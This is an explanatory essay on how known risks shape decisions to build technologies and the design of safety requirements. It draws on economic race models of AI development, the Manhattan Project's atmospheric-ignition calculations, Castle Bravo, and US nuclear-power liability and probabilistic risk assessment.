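# Do Known Risks Stop Technologies From Being Built, and How Should They Shape Safety Requirements?

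## What a known risk can change about a decision to build

People often understand that a technology is dangerous well before they finish building it. Engineers knew that nuclear reactors could release radioactive material and that airliners could crash, and they built both. Biologists have sometimes called off experiments they thought too dangerous. Companies that make the most capable AI models have warned of catastrophe and kept making them. A known danger can stop a project, delay it, change it or leave it as it was. Which of these happens depends largely on who would suffer the harm, whether somebody else would build the technology anyway, how well anyone can estimate the danger, and what rules apply.

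### Terms and possible responses

Safety engineers distinguish between "hazard" and "risk", which mean much the same thing in everyday speech. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international bodies for people who draft technical standards, defines a hazard as a potential source of harm, and a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. A flask of lethal virus is a hazard wherever it is kept. The risk depends on how likely the virus is to escape and how many people would fall ill, so moving the flask to a more secure laboratory lowers the risk but not the hazard. The guide defines safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on the current values of society. A safe machine can therefore still carry some risk, and two people who agree on the probability and severity of harm can still disagree about whether the machine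 is safe.

A risk acknowledgement is a statement by a developer or regulator that a technology could cause a named serious harm. The statement does not by itself oblige anyone to act. Deterrence means that a known risk causes someone not to build a technology, or to stop building it. This is hard to establish because projects also end when the money runs out or the device does not work, so an earlier warning is weak evidence of why a project ended. A moratorium is an agreed or ordered suspension of a defined activity. A safety requirement is a condition that a technology or its developer must meet before work or use may proceed.

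Someone who knows of a serious risk has four broad choices: carry on unchanged, carry on under safety requirements, pause until a stated condition holds, or abandon the work. In practice these overlap. A pause becomes abandonment if nobody ever meets its condition. Safety requirements can also cause a de facto halt, where development ends without a ban because meeting them costs too much or takes too long. The usual example is the rising cost of nuclear reactors.

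### Why a developer may build when society would not

Suppose a technology would be worth 10 to its developer and 40 to everyone else if it succeeds. It has a 10% chance of causing an accident instead, in which case the developer would lose 20 and society as a whole, including the developer, would lose 1,000. The developer's expected gain is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = +7, so it builds the technology. Society's expected gain is 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −55, so society would prefer that the developer not build it.

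Both sides use the same 10% chance of an accident. They differ because the developer collects a fifth of the benefit and bears a fiftieth of the harm (its loss might stop at 20 because a bankrupt company cannot pay more). The developer would go ahead at any accident chance below 33%, whereas society loses once the chance passes about 4.8%. Between those figures, the developer can sincerely acknowledge the risk and still find it worth taking.

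Now add a safeguard that cuts the chance of an accident to 1%.

| Choice | Developer expects | Society expects |
|---|---|---|
| Build without the safeguard | +7 | −55 |
| Build with the safeguard, at a cost of 5 | +4.7 | +34.5 |
| Build with the safeguard, at a cost of 15 | −5.3 | +24.5 |
| Do not build | 0 | 0 |

A safeguard that costs 5 turns a large loss for society into a large gain, but it leaves the developer 2.3 worse off, so the developer won't adopt it voluntarily. If a regulator makes the safeguard a condition of building, the developer complies, because building with it still earns 4.7 and not building earns nothing. If the safeguard costs 15, the same requirement stops the developer from building, even though society would have gained 24.5 from the safer version.

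Which of these happens depends on the price of the safeguard. Below 2.7, the developer would install it voluntarily. From 2.7 to 9.7, the developer installs it only if required to. From 9.7 to 39.5, the requirement ends the project, and society loses a technology that would have been worth having with the safeguard. Even then, the requirement is better than none, because society gets zero if the project ends and −55 if it goes ahead without the safeguard. People who complain that a safety rule killed a useful technology and people who defend the rule can therefore both be right.

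In the expensive case, a subsidy of a little over 5.3 would save the project, but making the developer pay for all the harm would not. Even with the cheap safeguard, a developer liable for the full 1,000 expects 9.9 − 10 − 5 = −5.1 and quits, because it would bear every loss while other people kept most of the gains.

### When developers race

The example has only one developer, so the technology is not built if that developer quits. Often, though, a developer who quits expects a rival to build it instead. The best-known case is the wartime atomic bomb project, which began out of fear that Germany would build the bomb first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) described this situation with a simple mathematical model in *Racing to the precipice*. They had AI in mind, but wrote that the model also fits other technologies where being first brings a large advantage.

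In their model, n teams compete. Each has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so taking more precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

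In a Nash equilibrium, no team can gain by changing its choice alone. Suppose that no team knows any capability, even its own. A team that reduces its precautions by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is seε/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and the reduction makes that win riskier by ε, for an expected loss of ε/n. The gain and loss balance at s = μ/(en), which leaves a disaster probability of 1 − μ/(en), or zero once μ reaches en.

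Armstrong and his co-authors also solve the cases in which each team knows its own capability and in which everybody knows everyone's. Setting μ to 1, so that dropping all precautions gains a team as much as the whole distance between the weakest and strongest possible competitor, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
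|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity between teams raises the chance of disaster in every case, and adding teams usually does too. But extra teams can lower it slightly when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, for example, the chance of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

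Surprisingly, a race between teams becomes more dangerous when they know how capable they are. A team that learns it is weak also learns that it can win only by being reckless. When all capabilities are public, the leader cuts its precautions just far enough that the runner-up no longer gains by competing. A narrow lead is dangerous because the leader then has to cut more.

The model's results depend heavily on its assumptions. Each team chooses once and cannot react to what the others do. All teams dislike each other equally, and only the winner's precautions matter. Most importantly, no team can pause or stay out of the race, so the model includes only one of the four responses to a known risk, which is to carry on with more or less care. It explains why competitors who fear a disaster might still skimp on safety, but because it rules out stopping, it cannot show that a known risk stops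 no one.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) restores the option to stop. Two firms each choose a speed at every moment, from zero to full, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed slower rate g. Danger begins when the leading firm gets ahead of safety, and a disaster ends both firms' profits for good. The firms race when the risk is low and hold back until safety catches up when it is high, even with no regulator and no concern for anyone else. At risk levels in between, either pattern can sustain itself. Joint restraint is worth at least as much to the firms as a joint race when the effective rate of disaster is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth they give up by slowing down, where α − β is the rate at which profits grow if both advance together at full speed.

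Knowing about a rival's progress helps here, unlike in the 2013 result. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal progress for a while, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival responds. The two results are compatible because the teams in the 2013 model move only once, so they can use information about rivals only to decide how much safety to give up, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms move repeatedly and can use it to respond to a breach.

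*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a much bleaker conclusion, that players race however large the catastrophe is. A shared catastrophe hurts the player who follows as much as the player who leads, so its size doesn't affect the choice between leading and following. This holds only if one player's restraint doesn't make the catastrophe less likely. When restraint does reduce the risk, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a larger catastrophe is a stronger reason to hold back.

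*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the usual view that competition over advanced AI is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that racing makes the opponent more likely to race and that the prize may be smaller than racers suppose.

A common rule might achieve much more than one cautious developer could alone. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives an illustrative calculation in which three AI labs pass through a dangerous period of rapid progress. If they race, the period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule sets the same share of computing power for capability research in every lab, the period lasts 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. A single lab that adopts that share alone achieves much less, because its rivals slow down only partway.

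Gan traces the haste to two causes. Each lab bears only part of the risk that its speed adds, as in the worked example, and each wants the commercial prize for arriving first. The contest for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the causes. That figure deserves caution because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from another group's scenario, and tuned the strength of the contest until the labs chose the speed he had assumed. A less fragile result is that racing labs in his model go too fast even by their own collective standard, since his common rule maximises only their joint payoff and ignores losses to everyone else.

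In the model, a pause ends the danger of training stronger systems, but the systems already in use stay dangerous in the meantime. A pause is worthwhile if safety research makes enough progress during it. Otherwise, it can just prolong exposure to existing systems.

### The Collingridge dilemma

All these calculations start from a given probability, but in real decisions people often argue about what that probability is. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, set out the standard version of this problem in 1980. Early in a technology's life, when controlling it would be easy, people know too little about its harmful consequences to justify control. By the time the consequences are clear, control has become "costly and slow", a phrase of his quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

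Collingridge thought some control was still possible if people made decisions they could later correct. He advised keeping several technical options open, keeping any one technology from becoming entrenched, and choosing designs that tolerate error. A system of many small units, for example, is easier to change than a few huge ones that depend on specialised infrastructure. Genus and Stirling point out that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies. His advice is good where mistakes are survivable, but it helps less with a harm that happens in full the first time.

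*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) questions the dilemma's assumptions about time, knowledge and who has the power to act. The assumption about knowledge is especially doubtful when people recognise a risk early, because they have already foreseen the harm. But they can know that a harm is possible without knowing its probability or which safeguard would work. *Social Control of Technological Risks* accordingly treats the tension between knowledge and control as more than a problem of timing, and points to a rival formulation by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that centres on uncertainty.

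Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the company could see in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons, but could not see what form the risk would take or how best to test for it. It feared that early rules would create pointless paperwork and miss the real danger, so it supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and tests. By 2026 Amodei judged the risks definite enough for compulsory testing, with government power to block a release. Requiring disclosure first is sensible when a risk is poorly understood, but it has the drawback Collingridge described, that binding control arrives after the technology has spread. Amodei worries that governments' early steps are at least a year behind.

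### Four kinds of safety requirement

A regulator's knowledge also limits the kinds of requirement it can usefully write. The US National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design* sorts safety rules by whether they require an action or a result, and by whether they address one contributor to the danger or the danger as a whole. Four kinds of requirement matter most for decisions about whether and how to build.

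A regulator can prescribe a design, such as a particular valve or grade of steel for a pipeline. An inspector can check compliance by looking. But the regulator must already know which design works, and for a new technology it may not. Coglianese and Crum (2025) give an example from AI in *Leashes, not guardrails*. A rule against using race as a variable will not end discrimination if a model can get much the same information from postal codes.

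A regulator can instead set a risk threshold, a stated level of risk above which the activity may not proceed, and leave the means to the developer. This allows cheaper and better solutions than officials would have thought of. But someone has to show that the technology meets the threshold, and for rare catastrophes operating experience accumulates too slowly to do so. Suppose the limit is one accident per 10,000 years of operation, and 100 machines have run for ten years without one. Machines ten times more dangerous than the limit allows would still have a 37% chance of producing that record. The evidence then has to come from calculation and testing, which depend on assumptions of their own.

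The third option is to require the developer to follow a process: analyse its own risks, choose safeguards, train its staff, document all of this and revise the plan at intervals. Coglianese and Crum favour this approach for AI because the technology is too varied and changes too fast for fixed rules. It leaves the choice of safeguards to the people who know the technology best. But a developer can follow the process faithfully and still be dangerous, since the rule sets no limit on the risk itself. The Regulatory Review's *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2017) adds that such rules work only as well as the firm can plan and the regulator can audit. In the worked example, a required risk analysis would have identified the safeguard costing 5, but the developer would still have had no reason to buy it.

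Finally, a regulator can place the burden of proof on the developer, who may not proceed without evidence that the technology is acceptably safe. This evidence often takes the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The National Academies class safety-case rules with required processes, and treat permits and licences as ways to enforce any type of rule. The burden of proof is still worth considering separately, because inconclusive evidence favours building if officials must prove danger, and waiting if the developer must prove safety.

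The worked example shows when each default is better. Suppose the safeguard costing 5 either works, leaving a 1% chance of an accident, or does nothing, leaving 10%, and nobody can tell which. Building with it gains society 34.5 if it works and loses society 60 if it doesn't, so building is worthwhile only if the safeguard has at least a 63% chance of working. Below that, society does better to make the developer show first that the safeguard works, though this will sometimes delay a technology whose safeguard does work.

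## The atomic bomb and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb worried that its explosion might set off nuclear reactions throughout the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They settled that question with a calculation. They also worried that the bomb would start an arms race, which they could not resolve by calculation, and those who tried to prevent one mostly failed.

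### How the question arose

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium or plutonium. Fusion, the joining of light nuclei, also releases energy, but it needs very high temperatures because nuclei are positively charged and repel one another. In 1941 Enrico Fermi suggested to Edward Teller that a fission explosion might be hot enough to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). Teller spent the next decade pursuing such a bomb, which the physicists called the "Super".

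In the summer of 1942 Robert Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley, including Teller, Hans Bethe and Emil Konopinski. Teller asked whether a fission bomb that could ignite a tank of deuterium might also ignite the nitrogen in the air. There was a similar question about the hydrogen in the sea. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan to consult Arthur Compton, his superior in the bomb project.

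Bethe stayed behind and worked on the problem. In a 1991 interview with Horgan (*Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*), he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Konopinski later made a more thorough calculation at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the bomb. In an account quoted in Time's *The Work of Many Men*, Teller also credited Konopinski with settling the matter.

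Because they feared that Germany would get the bomb first, Compton and Oppenheimer pressed ahead with the work while others calculated the danger, Philip Ball writes in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

Hitler also heard about this risk. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg could not assure him that a chain reaction would stop, and that Hitler disliked the prospect of the Earth becoming a glowing star under his rule. Germany's failure to build a bomb has a more ordinary explanation than this fear. According to Nautilus, German scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war.

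### Why the air would not burn

Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in LA-602, a secret Los Alamos report of August 1946. The report came a year after Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, so it may not match the reasoning that reassured the physicists beforehand. Its central comparison is between the rate at which hot air gains energy from fusion and the rate at which it loses energy as radiation. Burning can spread only if the gain is faster than the loss (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*).

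To calculate the gain, the three physicists chose the most dangerous reaction they could find. Two nitrogen nuclei fuse and break up into a magnesium nucleus and a helium nucleus, releasing 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). For each nitrogen nucleus, the air then gains energy at the rate

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

Here N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a given volume, v is the speed at which two of them approach each other, and σ is the cross section, the effective size of one nucleus as a target for another. The angle brackets mean an average over the speeds at a given temperature. The formula includes the half because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

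Nobody had measured σ for nitrogen. The physicists assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, which gives a cross section of about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁸ square metres). The more pessimistic of their two versions applied this value even to slow nuclei, which in reality almost never overcome their electrical repulsion. At a temperature of 10 MeV, or about 116 billion degrees Celsius, the formula gives a gain of about 1.3 million MeV per second for each nucleus.

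The loss comes mainly from electrons. Hot nuclei pass some of their energy to electrons, which emit X-rays as they swerve past other nuclei. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes. The physicists found the temperature at which electrons radiate energy as fast as they receive it, and used that temperature to calculate the loss. When scientists asked why fusion continues in the sun but would not in the sea, Bethe (1946) explained that stars can sustain it because their radiation takes so long to get out.

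LA-602 defines the "safety factor" as the ratio of the energy the air loses to the energy it gains from fusion. The air cools whenever this factor is above 1. The factor is in the thousands at lower temperatures and drops to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, so the air still cools there.

No bomb could heat the air to 10 MeV, the temperature at which the margin was only a factor of 1.6. Bethe estimated that the air around an atomic bomb would reach roughly a million degrees, about a hundred thousand times cooler. The hot region would also have to be large, because the helium nuclei from each reaction fly about 57 metres before they stop and would escape a smaller fireball. Heating a sphere of that radius to 10 MeV takes more than a million times the energy of the Trinity explosion. The forum post *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment for Pacing the Frontier* puts the real shortfall at a factor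 of about a hundred million, because most of a bomb's energy would not go into heating the nuclei. Hot electrons would also lose energy by colliding with X-rays, which adds to the margin.

In their summary, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called a chain reaction in air impossible. On the last page, however, they allowed a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and lacked good experimental support.

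### Compton's "three in a million"

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck interviewed Compton for *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* gives her account, in which Compton said he would not have gone ahead if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. The calculated chance was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller.

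This was probably never a risk threshold, although it looks like an early example of one. The physics does not yield a probability, since a safety factor of 1.6 compares two rates of energy flow. Buck also reported the number in her own words rather than in a direct quotation. Compton had described a different condition in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*, writing that the bombs must never be made unless Oppenheimer's team reached a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations repeat that memoir almost word for word.

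Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, that Compton never saw the calculations, and that ignition was impossible, not improbable. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, suspected that Bethe had grown sick of the subject and was playing down the concern that remained in 1945 (Horgan, 2023, *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*). Daniel Ellsberg argued in *The Doomsday Machine* that the physicists were more worried than they later admitted. Wellerstein doubts parts of that argument but agrees that the idea was harder to dismiss at the time than Bethe made it sound.

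At the Trinity test, Fermi offered bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe remembered this as a joke to relieve the tension. James Conant, one of the project's senior administrators, saw a flash so long and bright that he briefly thought the atmosphere had ignited.

None of these accounts cites a wartime document that contains Compton's number. The condition in his memoir did not delay the work, because the laboratory kept designing the bomb while its own theorists checked whether it was safe. They concluded that it was, so nobody can know whether a different conclusion would have stopped the project.

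A serious risk of igniting the atmosphere might have stopped the bomb from being built. Ignition would have killed the bomb's builders along with everyone else, whereas the developer in the earlier worked example could leave the harm to other people. It would also have made beating Germany worthless. Buck quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending mankind.

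Even if the limit had been real, it would have been hard to justify. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing everyone amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths. That is a small number compared with the war's toll, but it leaves out everyone who would have lived later. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, raised a similar objection in March 1946, before the navy's planned underwater test. He thought the case for taking even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe was very weak.

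### The arms race

In October 1945 Teller assured Fermi that the Super could not ignite the atmosphere, and wrote that its danger lay in human behaviour. Other physicists had worried about this since before the bomb project began. Leo Szilard had urged colleagues to keep fission research secret, with limited or ambiguous success, according to work reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). Soviet spies later obtained key ideas from Los Alamos despite its secrecy. The philosopher Toby Ord concludes from this that even a closely guarded project may have rivals close behind, leaving it little time to spend on safety.

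Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had joined the project because he thought only an Allied bomb could deter Germany from using one. He left Los Alamos at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its effort. Rotblat later wrote that some colleagues shared his doubts but stayed out of scientific curiosity, to shorten the war with Japan, or for fear of harming their careers. His departure is a clear case of a scientist being deterred from working on the bomb, but the project continued without him.

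In June 1945 a committee of Chicago scientists led by James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would make an arms race much harder to avoid. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries first, in a desert or on a barren island. The bomb was nearly finished by then, so they were trying to change how the government used it rather than whether it was built. A panel that included Compton and Oppenheimer advised immediate military use instead. CERN Courier describes the two men as mediators between their colleagues and politicians who wanted the advantage of being the only ones with the bomb, though it considers Oppenheimer's own sympathies unclear.

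After the war, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused, partly because it believed the plan would make American dominance permanent, according to work reviewed by Hatz.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the US government had to decide whether to begin full-scale development of the Super. That October the Atomic Energy Commission's General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, recommended against it. Six of the eight members present wrote that the United States should never produce such a bomb, which they feared could become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it an evil thing, but tied an American pledge not to develop it to a request that other countries pledge the same.

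President Truman overrode the committee. His advisers told him that the Soviet Union could build the weapon, and, according to Galison and Bernstein, he announced on 31 January 1950 that America would pursue it. As in the race model described earlier, fear of a rival outweighed fear of the weapon. Bethe had reasoned similarly during the war. He thought the hydrogen bomb "a terrible thing" but worked on the idea because he assumed that German scientists had thought of it too.

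The committee had technical doubts as well as moral ones. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that the 1949 design had made little technical sense, but that the design Teller and Stanislaw Ulam devised in 1951 was so "technically sweet" that nobody could argue against it on technical grounds. Some of the opposition had therefore come from a belief that the bomb might not work, and it weakened when a better design appeared.

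People still disagree about whether American restraint would have prevented the race. Herbert York, the first director of the weapons laboratory at Livermore, argued that the United States could have waited at little risk, because its stock of fission bombs would have protected it while it caught up with any Soviet success. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought that Stalin would have treated American restraint as a trick or a weakness. If Sakharov was right, the committee had identified a real danger that the United States could not avert alone. York's argument would still hold, because it concerns only the risk of waiting.

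### Castle Bravo and the limits of calculation

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, under the code name Castle Bravo. Its designers expected an explosion of about 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but it released about 15 megatons.

The bomb's fuel combined deuterium with two kinds of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces helium and tritium, another heavy form of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers had counted on this reaction, but they had treated lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, as almost inert. But a fast neutron can also break lithium-7 into helium, tritium and another neutron. The extra tritium caused more fusion, and the extra neutrons caused more fission in the bomb's uranium.

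Fallout from the test reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, whose radio operator later died. The Atomic Energy Commission announced that 28 Americans and 236 islanders had been moved "according to plans as a precautionary measure" and had no burns. *Experiment in Annihilation* calls this statement false.

Ord discusses both episodes in *The Precipice* (2020) and treats the Trinity test as the start of an age in which humanity can destroy itself. He points out that the physicists made two major thermonuclear calculations, one about the atmosphere and one about Bravo's yield, and got the second wrong. He concludes that such calculations were not reliable enough to stake humanity's future on, though not that Trinity had a 50% chance of destroying the world.

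Ord had developed the reasoning behind this in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg. When an argument concludes that a disaster is nearly impossible, most of the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is wrong:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the argument against ignition, if sound, rules it out completely, but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If a flaw would leave a 1 in 100 chance of ignition, the overall risk is 1 in 100,000, more than three times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton. These numbers are invented, but they show why Bethe's claim that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities" does not fully answer the worry. Even if the laws of physics make ignition impossible, the people deciding whether to test a bomb may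 have misunderstood those laws.

The ignition calculation was less vulnerable to a missing reaction than the Bravo calculation. Bravo's designers were trying to predict the yield, so one missing reaction was enough to make them wrong. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to rule out ignition, and they exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. An overlooked reaction would have changed their conclusion only if it overcame both the radiation losses and the enormous shortfall in heat. They did overlook one effect on the atmosphere, according to Wiescher and Langanke, though it posed no risk of ignition. Neutrons from nuclear tests turned nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14, roughly doubling carbon-14's share of the carbon in the air by the 1960s.

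Historians' evidence also counts against a popular story that the physicists knowingly risked destroying the world. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, repeated that story in a comment on a petition about the pace of AI development, writing that the Manhattan Project went ahead even though its scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere. Wellerstein thinks that the scientists did not expect ignition, but that their talk of tiny probabilities might still have unnerved a layman. Ord's argument does not depend on the popular story, because scientists can sincerely believe a test is safe and still be wrong.

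Later checks made an error much less likely. In March 1946 Bethe wrote that a detailed examination would be "absolutely essential" before the test of any improved bomb. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked Gregory Breit's group to redo the analysis from first principles, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. Experimenters at Oak Ridge used a purpose-built accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, and found that the nuclei fuse less readily than LA-602 had estimated. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the measurements.

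Livermore scientists ran the problem again on computers in 1975. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes a simulated 375-megaton explosion in air, with fusion rates set far above the measured ones. The reactions died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy.

All of this evidence came after Trinity. Teller told Fermi in the same 1945 letter that he thought the risk had been greater at that first test, because the physicists were extrapolating further from what they knew.

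## Civil nuclear power: from accident estimates to numerical safety goals

Reactor designers could not argue that a serious accident was physically impossible, as the bomb's designers could about burning the atmosphere. A power reactor builds up radioactive material that keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts and some of the material may escape. American officials had to estimate how likely such an accident was and decide how unlikely it should be. Their first estimate, in 1957, was little more than a guess, and they did not settle on numerical goals until 1986.

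### WASH-740 and the liability cap

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published its first estimate of the damage a reactor could do in March 1957. *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, usually known as WASH-740, considers a reactor producing 500 megawatts of heat, which the anti-nuclear newsletter Nuclear Monitor (2007) notes is small by later standards. The analysts placed the reactor 30 miles upwind of a major city and, in their worst case, assumed that half of the radioactive material in the core escaped. The Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)* gives the estimated harm as up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion of property damage.

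The AEC judged such an accident extremely unlikely but had no way to calculate its probability. Experts it consulted made guesses ranging from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion per reactor per year. A 1965 update, which the AEC did not release until 1973, raised the worst-case estimate to 45,000 deaths and $17 billion in damage.

Companies were already worried about liability. A Westinghouse vice president testified that his firm would not build even a test reactor without protection from Congress, according to the Multinational Monitor (1986). But in 1956, while Congress was still debating protection, the AEC issued construction permits for private plants at Dresden, near Chicago, and Indian Point, near New York. EBSCO's *Price-Anderson Act Limits Nuclear Liability* therefore overstates the effect of these worries when it claims that fear of an accident and its costs had prevented any company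 from building a nuclear plant.

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in September 1957. It limited total liability for one accident to $560 million. Private insurers would pay the first $60 million and the government the rest. In WASH-740's worst case, that amount would have covered 8% of the property damage, and the company running the reactor would have paid almost nothing beyond its premiums.

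The companies feared ruin, although the expected loss was small. Even at a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year, a $7 billion accident comes to an expected loss of $70,000 a year per reactor, a minor expense for a power plant. But no insurer would cover the full amount, and a company without cover risked losing everything it owned. The developer in the worked example at the start took too much risk because it had little to lose, whereas a tiny chance of ruin was enough to deter Westinghouse, which had a great deal to lose in its other businesses. As late as 1974, a White House memorandum, *Enrolled Bill H.R. 15323* (1974), described the threat of enormous claims as "a major, if not fatal, obstacle" if the industry had no protection against them.

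So the known risk probably would have kept many private companies out, although the people who testified wanted a subsidy and so had reason to exaggerate. It is much less clear that the risk would have stopped reactors from being built. The government paid for most of the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania, which started producing power in December 1957, and in 1956 the Senate had passed a bill for the AEC to build large reactors itself. In Britain and France, state-owned bodies built the reactors. Without the cap, the United States might well have had fewer reactors, built later and with more public money.

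The Act, since amended, is still in force. After an accident at any plant, every reactor's owner can now owe up to $165.9 million, which brings the total available for compensation to about $16.3 billion, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). This gives each owner a reason to care how its competitors run their plants. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the remaining subsidy was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, less than 1% of the cost of the electricity. That figure is an average, and the cap matters most in a rare, severe accident. Japan's government put the cost of the 2011 Fukushima accident at about $190 billion in 2016, more than eleven times what the American scheme would pay.

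### Building a probability out of smaller ones

Meltdowns are too rare for anyone to estimate their probability by counting past ones. In probabilistic risk assessment, engineers instead estimate the probabilities of the smaller failures that lead to a meltdown, many of which happen often enough to count, and then combine those probabilities.

Analysts start with an initiating event and draw an event tree, which branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Suppose that a cooling pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation. Emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 100, and if it fails the core melts. The containment, the strong building around the reactor, fails to hold the radioactive material in 1 meltdown out of 10. The tree has three ends:

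| After the pipe breaks | Calculation | Frequency per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling works | 0.001 × 0.99 | about 1 in 1,000 | No core damage |
| Cooling fails, containment holds | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.9 | 9 in a million | Meltdown, small release |
| Cooling and containment both fail | 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 | 1 in a million | Meltdown, large release |

The pipe break therefore contributes 1 in 100,000 to the yearly chance of a meltdown. Analysts repeat this for every initiating event they can think of and add up the results. They then estimate how far each radioactive release would spread and how many people it would harm.

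The 1 in 100 for emergency cooling comes from a second diagram, the fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its possible causes. If either of two pumps is enough to cool the reactor, and each fails to start 1 time in 10, both fail 1 time in 100. That holds only if the pumps fail independently. If a single cause, such as a flood or a maintenance error, disables both in 2% of emergencies, the chance that cooling fails becomes 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 3%, and the meltdown estimate triples.

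A common cause can disable several safety systems together. In March 1975 a worker checking for air leaks with a candle at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled all the emergency core cooling systems of one reactor, and operators had to improvise another way to keep the fuel under water. An analyst who had treated those systems as independent would have judged this combination of failures almost impossible.

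The tree also contains only the branches that somebody thought to include, so Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about flawed arguments applies here too.

### The Reactor Safety Study

In 1972, the AEC commissioned a team led by Norman Rasmussen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to carry out the first full assessment of this kind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, published the final version that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, or WASH-1400. Rasmussen's team studied two reactors in detail and extrapolated the results to a fleet of 100.

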